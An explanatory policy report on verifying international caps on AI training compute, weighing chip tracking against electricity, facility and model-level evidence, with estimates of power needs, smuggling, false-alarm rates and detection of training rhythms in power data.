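# Whether energy, facility and model-level evidence can replace chip-based AI verification

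## How AI chips are used to check agreements, and why that may get harder

AI verification is how one party to an agreement about artificial intelligence checks whether another party is keeping it. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists many things a government might want to check, including a developer's safety tests, the uses of a finished system and the amount of hardware behind it. This report covers only agreements that would cap the scale of AI training, on the theory that the largest training runs produce the most capable and most dangerous systems. No such treaty is in force, but several groups have drafted one. Most proposals rely on counting the specialized chips that training needs, locating them and monitoring their use.

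### Training runs, compute and thresholds

An AI model consists largely of numbers called weights, many billions in the biggest systems. In a training run, a developer feeds the model data, measures how far its output is from the target, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this for weeks or months. This requires many AI chips exchanging results at high speed. IAPS's *Introduction to AI chip making in China*, a primer from a policy think tank, puts the number needed for frontier systems at tens of thousands and growing.

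Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia H100, a widely used data-center chip. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes the conversion as dividing a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. The measure leaves out memory and software, so it can overstate how useful a chip is if its peak speed is high but it is hard to use.

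A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which an agreement's rules apply. Proposals put it between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP. Two sets of rules that are not treaties use thresholds in that range. The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP.

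The choice of threshold determines how large a cluster inspectors must be able to find. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training, and a well-run job gets perhaps 40 percent of that. At this rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 1,000 H100s for a month, and a cluster of that size fits in one server hall. A run of 10^27 FLOP takes a million H100s for the same period, and the facility housing them would be one of the largest industrial sites on Earth.

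*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft for a coalition led by the United States and China, defines its limits on training in FLOP. To enforce those limits, it relies on tracking chips and checking how they are used.

### What inspectors would do with chips

The first step is to locate the chips, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes two ways to do it. Inspectors can visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none are removed. Alternatively, servers at known places can check a chip's location remotely. They send the chip a challenge, it signs a reply with a secret key, and the delay limits how far away it can be, since a signal in optical fiber travels only about 200 kilometers per millisecond. The weak point of this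 second method is the key, because someone who extracts it can sign replies from anywhere.

Nvidia is planning a crude commercial version of the second method. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that the company will verify the location of chips at AI cloud companies outside the United States, but has given no start date. The article cites an estimate by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, which is enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China but far too coarse to identify a building.

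Once inspectors have a count, they can calculate the most chips that a hidden site could hold. They take the number that factories have made and subtract those at declared sites and those that owners have scrapped. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling, includes a smaller example of this subtraction. The Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia's own catalog of the company's sites listed about 86,000. The gap of 50,000, which could be found only by comparing the two records, does not by itself prove smuggling, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of those chips went to China.

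Owners might still use chips whose location is known for a forbidden run. Scher and Thiergart call one answer "compute accounting". A data center keeps a registry of everything its chips have done, lets inspectors verify as much of it as they can, and then shows that the unverified remainder is too small to matter. A site with 10,000 H100s could do about 10^25 FLOP in a month. If inspectors can vouch for 95 percent of its chip-hours, the other 5 percent amount to about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, half of the lowest threshold. If the owner can continue a secret run from one month to the next, it could reach that threshold in about two months.

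Scher and Thiergart would monitor both chips and data centers, but they expect chips to be the more reliable evidence, even though data centers are much bigger. Developers can increasingly spread one training run over many sites, covert data centers may be hard to detect, and chips are more closely tied than buildings to the activity that an agreement regulates. The chip supply chain is also narrow enough to monitor.

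### Shavit's scheme

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) presents the best-known design for checking what chips have done (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022). Shavit assumes an opponent who will cheat only if the cheating can stay hidden, and who may have help from government hackers.

1. Countries that produce chips keep track of every one of them, so that no owner can buy extra chips and understate the total.
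2. Firmware, the low-level software built into a chip, occasionally saves a copy of whatever portion of a model's weights sits in the chip's memory. Security features in the hardware vouch that the owner has not replaced the firmware.
3. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run: the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights.
4. Inspectors pick chips at random and read their logs. For every saved snapshot the developer has to produce the transcript of the run it came from. Both items change hands as hashes, short digital fingerprints that do not reveal the contents.
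5. The two sides re-run training from the transcript, under conditions that protect the developer's secrets, and check that it leads to the snapshot in the log. If it does, the transcript is genuine, and inspectors can establish from it how much compute the run used, what data went in, or how the model scores on a test of dangerous abilities.

Random sampling keeps the work manageable. Suppose that one chip in a hundred took part in a forbidden run and that each of those chips saved at least one snapshot. An inspector who reads the logs of 300 randomly chosen chips then has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that took part (1 − 0.99^300), whether the owner has fifty thousand chips or five million. If the run used one chip in a thousand, the inspector would need to sample about 3,000 for the same chance. Sampling cannot find a chip that is missing from the register, which is why the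 scheme needs its first step.

The logged weight snapshots, when matched to a transcript, can also help distinguish training a harmful model from training a beneficial one. Observing the building can't reveal this difference because, as Shavit points out, both kinds of training take the same hardware and differ at most in code and data.

Shavit presented the scheme as a list of open problems, many of which remain unsolved. Re-running a rival's workloads requires a data center that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart consider hard to achieve, and most of the methods they surveyed needed years of research first. David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, still judges the tools unready to deploy in a December 2026 survey, *Recent work on AI workload verification*. By this account, a treaty to pause training today would probably mean switching data centers off and relying on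 inspectors and satellites. Checking what chips do is therefore the least mature part of chip-based verification. Methods for counting chips are more mature because of how the industry is structured.

### Why anyone can count chips today

Very few companies can make an advanced AI chip, and they depend on one another. *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence*, a briefing from the supply-chain data vendor WireScreen, lists the main companies at each step. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Only TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates the processors and packages them (joins them to their memory) at scale. That memory, called high-bandwidth memory, is stacked in layers for speed and comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea. Nvidia, the main designer, holds roughly 85 percent of the market for data-center AI chips.

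Inspectors can compare records from across the supply chain to check how many chips were made. Each finished chip needs a processor, several memory stacks and a slot on a packaging line, and different companies in different countries keep the records for each. A manufacturer trying to hide some of its chips would also have to account for the memory used in them.

Leaving ordinary electronics out of a count of AI chips makes little difference. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* gives the price of an H100 as $40,000 and argues that hundreds of small consumer chips are a poor substitute because delays and memory limits waste most of their nominal speed. Most AI-relevant hardware is also concentrated in a few places. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview about one verification plan, put the share of AI-relevant compute in large data centers that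 governments could declare at about 99 percent.

### Why the count may get worse

China is trying to build its own chip supply chain. The US House Select Committee on the CCP found that weak chipmaking equipment still leaves China with weaker chips and a dependence on foreign cloud computing. It also found that China remains the largest market for chipmaking equipment despite the restrictions, and that gaps in the rules on servicing let Chinese factories keep restricted tools running. Their output so far looks modest. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had acquired about 1.2 million H100-equivalents through legal imports and domestic production by the end of 2025. About 220,000 of those were H20s, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, so Chinese factories made at most a million, under 5 percent of the world's stock.

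For verification, the structure of China's chip supply chain matters more than the number of chips it produces. The existing chain runs through Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Taiwan and the United States. If China replicates it domestically, which IAPS calls a formidable challenge, one government will have authority over all the records. Foreign inspectors could still count Chinese chips, but only inside Chinese factories and with Chinese permission, and they could no longer check their counts against deliveries from suppliers in other countries.

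Shavit warned in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips without the security features that the scheme needs, and that governments might be unable to refit or even find many of them. A training run small enough to fit on the untracked chips can escape detection. Shavit expected this problem to shrink as newer chips outperformed the old ones. Scher and Thiergart see a partial fix in retrofitting each existing chip with a secure processor and an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it, but this helps only with chips that inspectors can reach.

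Smuggling adds to the stock of chips that verifiers cannot account for. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of all the computing power in China and 3 percent of the world's. The estimate combines two calculations. The first starts from indictments and press investigations, which allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted, and scales up to include undetected cases, giving 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers on China's gray market by their likely sales, giving 700,000. It is somewhat reassuring that the two results are close, but both depend on guesses about undetected smuggling. The first calculation allows for anywhere from 10 to 80 percent of smuggling being detected.

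At the rate used above, 660,000 H100s working together would pass 10^26 FLOP in under five days, but the smuggled chips are not all in one place. Press reports describe scores of sellers, many of them moving a few dozen or a few hundred chips at a time. The smuggling also took place under export controls that China had no part in enforcing, so it is a poor guide to how many chips would be diverted if Beijing were a party to an agreement and let inspectors in. It does mean that any agreement would begin with a large number of chips whose whereabouts American records do not show.

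The last reason is that the threshold for how many missing chips would matter falls over time. Chips and training methods improve every year, so a given level of ability takes less hardware, and a stock of missing chips that is harmless today may not be harmless later.

### How long the window might last

The most detailed plan built on chip tracking is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario by Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors. In its recommended course, Plan A, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040. For the plan to work, the checks would have to hold for about eleven years.

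*Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), written by a contributor to the project, estimates that inspectors could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips through customer records and the large size of the sites. It says a secret project with the other 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The 98.5 percent estimate looks optimistic beside Epoch AI's figures, in which smuggled chips alone made up 3 percent of the world's stock in 2025. It is more plausible if that stock has multiplied by 2029, because the chips already smuggled would then be a much smaller share. The plan's supplement on covert projects, quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, estimates that a Chinese effort begun a year before the deal could divert 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without leaving unambiguous evidence.

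Astral Codex Ten also argues that the approach fails altogether once academic-grade hardware is enough to train a dangerous system. Anyone could then be hiding a few scattered supercomputers, which would make a deal between parties who distrust each other impossible. According to the essay, the deal should achieve its purpose "before a few decades are up".

Readers of the plan disagreed about whether there would be even that much time. In the online discussion after the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter guessed that heavy restrictions on the supply of compute would by themselves provide 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. Another thought researchers would probably find and publish a learning method efficient enough to reach superhuman ability on modest hardware, but gave no date. A third replied that about 90 percent of progress in training methods depends on large amounts of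 compute. If so, limits on chips would also slow the research that could make those limits irrelevant.

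## What a replacement for chip records would have to do

If chip records became unreliable, inspectors would still have other evidence. A large training run uses electricity, it needs a building with cooling equipment, and it leaves a finished model behind. One response to the troubles of chip tracking is therefore that inspectors could manage without it. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

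1. Training a dangerous model takes a great deal of electrical power.
2. Nobody can hide power use and buildings on that scale.
3. Inspectors who see such a site can tell that it is training AI.
4. Tests of finished models catch any training that the inspectors missed.
5. The evidence arrives early enough to act on.

### Objections to the premises

How much power a forbidden training run draws depends on where the agreement sets its compute limit. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 5,000 H100s draw about 6 MW, or 1.2 kW per chip. At that rate, a month-long run of 10^27 FLOP on a million H100s draws 1.2 GW, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. A month-long run of 10^24 FLOP draws 1.2 MW, about as much as 1,100 American homes. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements. Four of them set a hard limit on training, two at 10^27 FLOP,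 one at 10^25 and one at 10^24. Power use looks like a promising way to detect runs that break the 10^27 limits, but a poor way to detect runs that only just break the 10^24 limit.

Very large sites are hard to hide. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* says that a data center with hundreds of thousands of chips needs transmission lines that are visible even in public satellite images. An owner could bury the lines, but this takes a long time and the digging would be visible to satellites. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) list some ways to avoid detection, such as putting the data center inside a power plant, building it underground, or pumping its heat into a large body of water. A government may not need the grid. The US Navy has at least 100 reactors, each producing tens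 to low hundreds of megawatts of electricity, and Scher and Thiergart think a state could covertly set up a few hundred megawatts for a secret run, though not easily.

Even if inspectors find a large load, it may not be an AI data center. They would look for demand that stays high and flat day and night, but cold stores, telephone exchanges, cryptocurrency mines and many factories have the same pattern. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of about 10 GW, the largest up to 500 MW. If the load is an AI data center, it may only be running finished models, which the draft agreement allows, rather than training new ones. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of Scher and Thiergart's report suggests using power draw and network traffic to tell these uses apart, but it proposes this as a check on data centers that inspectors have already identified.

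Testing a model requires access to it, and a developer who has broken an agreement has no reason to hand the model over and can keep it in-house to speed up further AI research. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that the effects of a forbidden model might not show until it had already done harm or given its owner an unfair advantage.

Training can also finish before anyone acts. According to the draft agreement, 10,000 H100-equivalents running at full speed would reach the agreement's limit of 10^24 FLOP in 1.2 days. Evidence that a run had started would probably come too late to stop it, so inspectors would have to find the site while the owner was still building it. A limit of 10^26 FLOP would give them about four months from the start of a run.

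### Who would leave the chips out

Few published writers, if any, defend all five premises. Most people who write about power and buildings as evidence want to use them alongside chip tracking. The United Nations report calls large-scale computing "detectable" because of its physical size, but uses this to argue for hardware controls. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an essay on lessons from arms control, observes that data centers and their power sources are visible, and that an agreement could require their owners to produce logs. In the agreement Daley sketches, inspectors still compare those logs with chip inventories.

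Baker and colleagues make the boldest claim for verification without chips. They describe six layers of verification and say that any one, fully implemented, could eventually verify compliance on its own. Three of the six need no access to chips: whistleblower programs, staff interviews, and spying by national intelligence agencies. They reason that large projects involve too many people to keep a secret. OpenAI credited 287 of its own contributors on GPT-4, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 on Gemini. They admit that nobody knows how well these methods would work against a small, loyal and closely watched team, and that automation may shrink the teams.

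This does little to support replacing chip records with evidence from power use and buildings. The same paper lists satellite images, searches for undeclared clusters and the sorting of workloads by power draw among 15 methods it calls "merely supplemental". Each of the 15 is either too narrow to do any part of the job in full or can clearly be evaded. The best published support for doing without chip data therefore depends on what people are willing to say.

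The case for physical evidence is stronger if the agreement is drastic enough. David (in Somerville) expects that a training pause today would require shutting down AI data centers. Inspectors would then no longer have to distinguish training from the ordinary running of models, because any AI data center drawing substantial power would be in violation. The shutdown would also end every service those data centers provide.

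Nuclear arms control also offers a partial precedent. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) notes that under some of their arms treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union tracked each other's ready-to-use nuclear weapons using only satellites and, presumably, spies. But missile silos and bombers are easier to recognize than data centers, which can look like warehouses.

### The case for tracking chips

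Scher and Thiergart explain in an appendix why they prefer tracking chips to tracking buildings, using the example of a training run that needs 100,000 H100s. A cheating government could split the run among 20 sites with 5,000 chips each, and could afford to do so even if it made the run 30 percent more expensive. Each site would draw only 6 MW, and hundreds of data centers are bigger than that. Scher and Thiergart expect that a state could also disguise the extra cooling. Such sites would become harder to detect over time, since each year chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt as the year before.

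They add that searching for data centers targets the wrong thing, because inspectors would only be looking for AI chips once inside. A rule that made countries declare every site above 5 MW would also cover classified government networks, which no government wants foreigners to visit. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that more than 80 percent of data center power had nothing to do with AI, but the estimate is from 2024 and the share must be lower now. Epoch AI covers 99 AI data centers with a combined capacity of 20.4 GW. *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023) puts the consumption of the whole data center industry at about 45 GW.

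By contrast, fewer than 20 plants make the relevant chips. But Scher and Thiergart concede that monitoring data centers may be enough where nobody is trying very hard to cheat, such as when a government regulates its own companies.

Koopmanschap and Barten also argue that with working chip records, inspectors have to find hidden sites only once, when the agreement begins. After that, every new chip goes from the factory to a monitored building, so no new hidden site can fill with chips. Without the records, inspectors have to keep searching, because any new building might hold new chips.

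Chip data currently accounts for far more chips than facility searches do. Epoch AI had located the buildings that house 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, but had traced 78 percent to the companies that own them. The comparison is a little unfair to facility searches, since Epoch AI looked only for large sites and used only public sources. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further tracing would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, which gives a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. Satellite images and power data can identify suspicious sites, but they don't provide such a limit.

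### Five tests for any signal

A signal that is meant to take over some of this work has to pass five tests.

- Coverage is the share of sites or training runs above the threshold that give off the signal at all. The draft agreement rates power monitoring as very useful for finding foreign clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more and gives it no rating below that. It rates supply-chain tracking as very useful down to 16. These are the drafters' judgments, not measurements.
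- Discrimination is the ability to tell AI training from other activity, both from other industries and from the running of finished models.
- Timeliness is whether the signal appears early enough for timely detection, meaning that other countries can still stop the violation or cancel the advantage it brings.
- Resistance to disguise is how much trouble and expense it takes to suppress or fake the signal. Disguise can create new evidence: Baker and colleagues note that a state hiding a data center underwater might have to hire one of the few companies that know how to build one, and somebody there might talk.
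- Consent is what the inspected country has to permit. Satellites need no permission, aircraft need access to airspace, and electricity records need either a cooperative utility or a spy.

Governments may withhold consent to protect their secrets as well as their sovereignty. Daley draws on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the access that reassures one side can also expose the other side's weaknesses. A signal may therefore pass the other four tests and still be unacceptable to every government.

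Wasil and colleagues set a shorter standard, under which verification should give "early and reliable" warning. They define early as before the violator has gained any meaningful advantage, and reliable as very likely to detect a violation. This standard doesn't account for false alarms, so a method that flagged every large building on Earth would count as perfectly reliable despite being useless.

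### How false alarms swamp a search

False alarms matter because lawful sites far outnumber hidden ones. Pilz and Heim estimated, with 70 percent confidence intervals, that the world had 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW in 2023, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. For the largest sites, they added up what big technology companies report and checked the total against the industry's power consumption. They expected to have missed many small company-owned sites and many sites in China, and they thought only a small fraction of the large sites held big AI clusters.

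Now suppose that exactly one of these 1,325 sites is hidden. Inspectors have a method that, to use illustrative rates, flags a hidden site 90 percent of the time and wrongly flags a lawful one 5 percent of the time. On average, the method produces 0.9 correct flags and about 66 false ones (5 percent of 1,324), so the chance that any given flag is real is 0.9 / 67.1, or about 1.3 percent.

| Sites searched | Expected correct flags | Expected false flags | Share of flags that are real |
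|---|---|---|---|
| 335 | 0.9 | 17 | 5% |
| 1,325 | 0.9 | 66 | 1.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.9 | 500 | 0.18% |
| 30,000 | 0.9 | 1,500 | 0.06% |

For half the flags to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 1,500 for the 1,325 large sites, and to about one in 33,000 for the 30,000.

Inspectors can check a flag by visiting, but visits are scarce. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, when seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. The talks failed, and the treaty the two countries signed later that year did not ban underground tests. At seven visits a year, inspectors would need more than nine years to check the 66 false alarms in the example.

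The real search could be harder or easier than this. A hidden data center would probably be disguised as something else, so inspectors would have to search smelters and warehouses too. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the load of a small, 100 kW site looks like that of a mid-size commercial customer, and there are millions of those. But inspectors could rule out lawful sites they have already visited, as long as they can tell if AI chips arrive there later.

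## Electricity use as a sign of AI training

Electricity is the physical evidence most directly tied to computing, because every operation a chip performs uses energy. Inspectors can therefore estimate how much power a forbidden training run would need, but it is much harder to tell from a large electrical load that somebody is training a model.

### From FLOP to megawatts

An H100 and its share of the server around it draw about 1.3 kW, slightly more than Scher and Thiergart assume. At the speed and utilization used earlier, which come to 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 10,000 chips reach 10^25 FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, on 13 MW. In general:

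power = training compute × power per chip / (useful operations per second per chip × length of the run)

For a given kind of chip, a compute threshold determines how much energy a run uses, but not how much power it draws. A 10^25 FLOP run on H100s uses about 9 GWh whether it takes a month or a year. Over a year, it needs only about 800 chips and 1 MW. A company racing its competitors would not wait that long, but a government hiding a run might, especially if the agreement had stopped everyone else from doing such runs.

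Newer hardware needs less power for the same work. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that OpenAI's Stargate Abilene site in Texas will perform 2 × 10^21 operations a second, and its planned capacity is 1.2 GW. This is a little over twice as many operations per watt as an H100 performs, so the 29-day run to 10^25 FLOP would need 6 MW instead of 13 MW.

One 72-chip rack of Vera Rubin, Nvidia's 2026 generation, draws 190 to 230 kW, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of the engineering literature. If work per watt has risen 1.6-fold every year since the H100 came out in 2022, the rate Scher and Thiergart use, 2026 hardware is about 6.6 times as efficient as the H100 and the run needs 2 MW, or roughly ten such racks. If Vera Rubin is only as efficient as Abilene, the run needs about thirty racks.

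| Training compute | H100s for a 29-day run | Power on H100s | Power at Abilene's efficiency | Power on 2026 hardware, if the trend held | Power on H100s over a full year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 1,000 | 1.3 MW | 0.6 MW | 0.2 MW | 0.1 MW |
| 10^25 FLOP | 10,000 | 13 MW | 6 MW | 2 MW | 1 MW |
| 10^26 FLOP | 100,000 | 130 MW | 60 MW | 20 MW | 10 MW |
| 10^27 FLOP | 1,000,000 | 1,300 MW | 600 MW | 200 MW | 100 MW |

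On that trend, the power needed to exceed a fixed threshold halves about every year and a half. But Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year, so their power roughly triples annually unless the runs get longer. Electricity use is therefore becoming a better sign of a frontier run, but a worse sign of a run that barely exceeds a threshold set years earlier.

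Converting a measured load back into FLOP is much less exact. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured the energy per operation of an Nvidia A100, the H100's predecessor, in 60 combinations of number format, memory use and input data. The results ranged 25-fold, from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules per operation, and number format alone accounted for a factor of 13.5. The lowest figure came from multiplying zeros, which is not something a real training run would do, and within one common 16-bit format the range was only twofold. But an inspector who doesn't know the format faces an uncertainty larger than the tenfold difference between limits of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP.

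### What utility records show

A utility's meter records how much power a customer draws, how steady the draw is and when it began. Choukse, Warrier and colleagues (2025), engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, write in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* that utilities compare planned with actual use every 5 to 15 minutes. On that timescale, a training run appears as a large, nearly constant load. Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, which would have drawn about 21 MW by the conversion above.

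If a site's power draw rises from nothing to 13 MW in a few weeks, inspectors can tell roughly when the owner switched the equipment on and compare that with what the owner declared. They can also use the start date to estimate the most training that could have happened there since, though the estimate is uncertain because the energy used per operation is uncertain.

The company that delivers the power holds these records, and a regional grid operator may hold some of them too. National statistics cannot replace them, because even a 1.3 GW training run is only about 0.1 percent of China's electricity generation, by Epoch AI's figures. Researchers also disagree about how much electricity data centers use in total. *Building accurate energy use statistics for data centers* (2026) reports estimates of their worldwide consumption in 2020 ranging from 196 to 1,200 TWh. The difference equals a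 constant load of about 115 GW, enough to power almost 90 training runs of 1.3 GW each.

### Loads that look the same

Large, steady loads are common. Koopmanschap and Barten name smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants and big hospital or university campuses as customers that can draw 10 MW around the clock. At 1 MW, the list also includes hotels and supermarkets with a lot of refrigeration.

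Some of these are easy to rule out by other means. A working smelter takes in ore and ships metal, and a chemical plant has tanks and deliveries. A cryptocurrency mine is harder to rule out because it is also a building full of chips that uses electricity and gives off heat. The 137 American mines counted by the government average 75 MW each. That is enough power for about 58,000 H100s, which would perform 10^25 FLOP in five days.

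Ordinary cloud computing also closely resembles AI training in its electricity use. The US Department of Energy describes the demand of regular data centers as relatively constant. According to Epoch AI, their racks commonly use about 10 kW each, while a rack of recent AI chips uses more than 100 kW. Somebody in the server hall could easily see the difference, but a utility's meter shows only the total for the site.

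Even a confirmed AI data center may not be training models. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) cites a projection by the equipment maker Schneider Electric that serving users will account for 85 percent of AI computing load by 2028. User demand tends to follow the working day, so hourly electricity records could show that a site is serving users. But an operator can fill the quiet hours with work that isn't urgent, such as processing documents in bulk, and the load then looks as flat as a training load.

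### The rhythm of a training run

The power draw of a training run varies widely over a few seconds. In each step, thousands of chips compute at close to full power, then draw much less while they pause to exchange results. The cycle repeats roughly once a second. Because the chips are synchronized, their swings in power add up instead of canceling out.

Choukse and colleagues published power readings from a large-scale training job on H100 racks, where most of the fluctuation fell between 0.2 and 3 Hz (cycles per second). They put the swings in the biggest jobs at tens or hundreds of megawatts. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025) also shows less frequent interruptions, with chip power dropping quickly whenever the developers' system saved a copy of the model.

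Serving users produces much weaker power swings than training does. Requests arrive at different times, and *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) notes that the work may be spread over smaller groups of synchronized servers. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) says that serving does not create similar electrical patterns.

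Grid operators have already noticed these power swings. Slides from CIGRE USNC (2025), an association of power engineers, list an oscillation from a computing load in Texas and another from a data center served by Dominion, a utility in Virginia. *Large Electronic Load Sub-Synchronous Oscillation (LEL-SSO) Power Variation Challenges and Discussion* (Zhang and Rose, 2026), produced for the Texas grid operator ERCOT, reports that rapid power changes of the kind AI training causes have occurred in the field. In May 2026 NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, issued its highest level of alert about computing loads. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) attributes the alert to sudden drops in demand and "significant oscillations that occur in seconds".

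These reports are good evidence that regular power swings from very large training runs reach the grid, but grid operators already know who their large customers are, whereas an inspector looking for a hidden run has to start from the power readings. Smaller runs also produce smaller swings. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) presents a widely used model of training power in which the load falls by about 30 percent during each exchange of results. For a 13 MW run, that is a drop of about 4 MW, which is unlikely to disturb a regional grid.

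*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) is the best test so far of whether the rhythm can separate training from serving. It uses simulated five-minute power recordings for a whole site, half with a dominant training run and half with the site mainly serving users. The paper's detection software follows the strongest slowly moving frequency through each recording, because the pace of a real run drifts as chips overheat or network links clog up, and a search for one fixed frequency would soon lose it. With a meter that takes at least two readings a second, the software caught at least 96 percent of the training runs and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the serving sites.

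With a slower meter taking one reading a second, the software caught only 33 percent of the runs. Averaging each reading over a full second was just as damaging, because the average covers a whole cycle and hides the swing. A utility that records a customer's use every 5 to 15 minutes is taking readings 600 to 1,800 times too slowly. Some grid instruments are much faster, and the Department of Energy describes a technical report on how well they can detect oscillations from AI sites. Anyone looking for the signal would have to obtain those readings or install a suitable meter.

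With a false-alarm rate of 1 percent and a test every five minutes, an honest site would set off about three alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues reduce this by combining the evidence from a whole day. In their simulations, only 3 of 2,000 honest sites then set off an alarm. A search of thousands of buildings would still produce some false alarms at that rate.

There are two bigger reasons for caution. First, the recordings are synthetic, because companies don't publish whole-facility measurements. The training half of the simulation is based on published power measurements, but the researchers constructed the serving half themselves and have not checked it against real recordings. Second, the software detects a regular cycle, whatever its cause. Bulk jobs on finished models can have one, as can pools of servers that only read users' prompts. On a single A100, the chip's own power controller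 produced a cycle at 0.31 to 0.45 Hz. The experiment did not include smelters or cryptocurrency mines.

Scher and Thiergart expected in 2024 that a government determined to cheat could make its workloads hard to classify by power use. They thought the method might work if inspectors could also see the code temporarily, which would give them correctly labeled examples from the same site. In the simulations, most attempts to hide a run by rearranging its schedule either failed or became expensive. But the rhythm in power use can also disappear when nobody is trying to hide a run.

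### Smoothing for the grid's sake

Power swings near 1 Hz can set off oscillations in long transmission lines, and faster ones can damage the shafts of turbines. *EasyRider* (2026), which presents a power supply designed to absorb the swings, says that some new data centers have been refused because of the instability training could cause. Data center owners therefore have every reason to smooth their load, and Choukse and colleagues compare three ways to do it:

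- Software can give a chip throwaway calculations whenever its real work pauses. Their version slowed training by less than 5 percent.
- The chip can enforce a minimum power draw. Nvidia's GB200 allows a floor of up to 90 percent of rated power. In a simulation using the recorded H100 job, this raised energy use by 10.5 percent.
- Batteries or capacitors in the rack can charge during the pauses and discharge while the chips compute. This wastes little energy but requires extra equipment.

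Companies already use some methods of smoothing AI power spikes. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes software that the company deployed on real training jobs. When power use in a rack fitted with the EasyRider prototype fell by 80 percent, the rack's draw from the grid changed gradually over tens of seconds.

Grid operators in some places may soon require smoothing. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) points to connection requirements that limit the size of a site's oscillations, and ERCOT is working on its own. Such rules protect the grid by suppressing the oscillations that a treaty inspector would want to measure. A government violating the treaty could also cite the rules as an innocent reason for having batteries.

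Training may still be detectable after its power swings are partly smoothed. When Kimpson and colleagues removed half of the signal around the run's main frequency, detection barely fell. Removing at least 90 percent of it at 1.0 to 1.2 Hz cut detection to between 45 and 63 percent. A battery system large enough to cancel the swings would leave no rhythm at the grid connection, so inspectors would need a meter inside the site, between the batteries and the chips. None of this equipment hides the size of the load, and a minimum power draw increases it.

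### Who controls the records

All of this assumes that inspectors can get honest data. China's grid companies are state-owned, so if the Chinese government broke an agreement, it would control the evidence of its electricity use. It could withhold a customer's records or list the load under a factory's name, and only a spy inside the utility could reveal the actual use. Most American utilities are private, but the US government could presumably classify the records of a secret project.

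Honest records may also be less informative than inspectors would like. In its May alert, NERC (2026) found that the companies running the American grid generally lacked adequate procedures for handling the risks of computing loads. A foreign inspectorate would start without these companies' legal access to their customers or their strong interest in preventing outages.

On-site generation keeps much of the load out of the utility's records. Choosing it isn't suspicious, since Abilene was designed to start on gas power generated on site and connect to the grid later.

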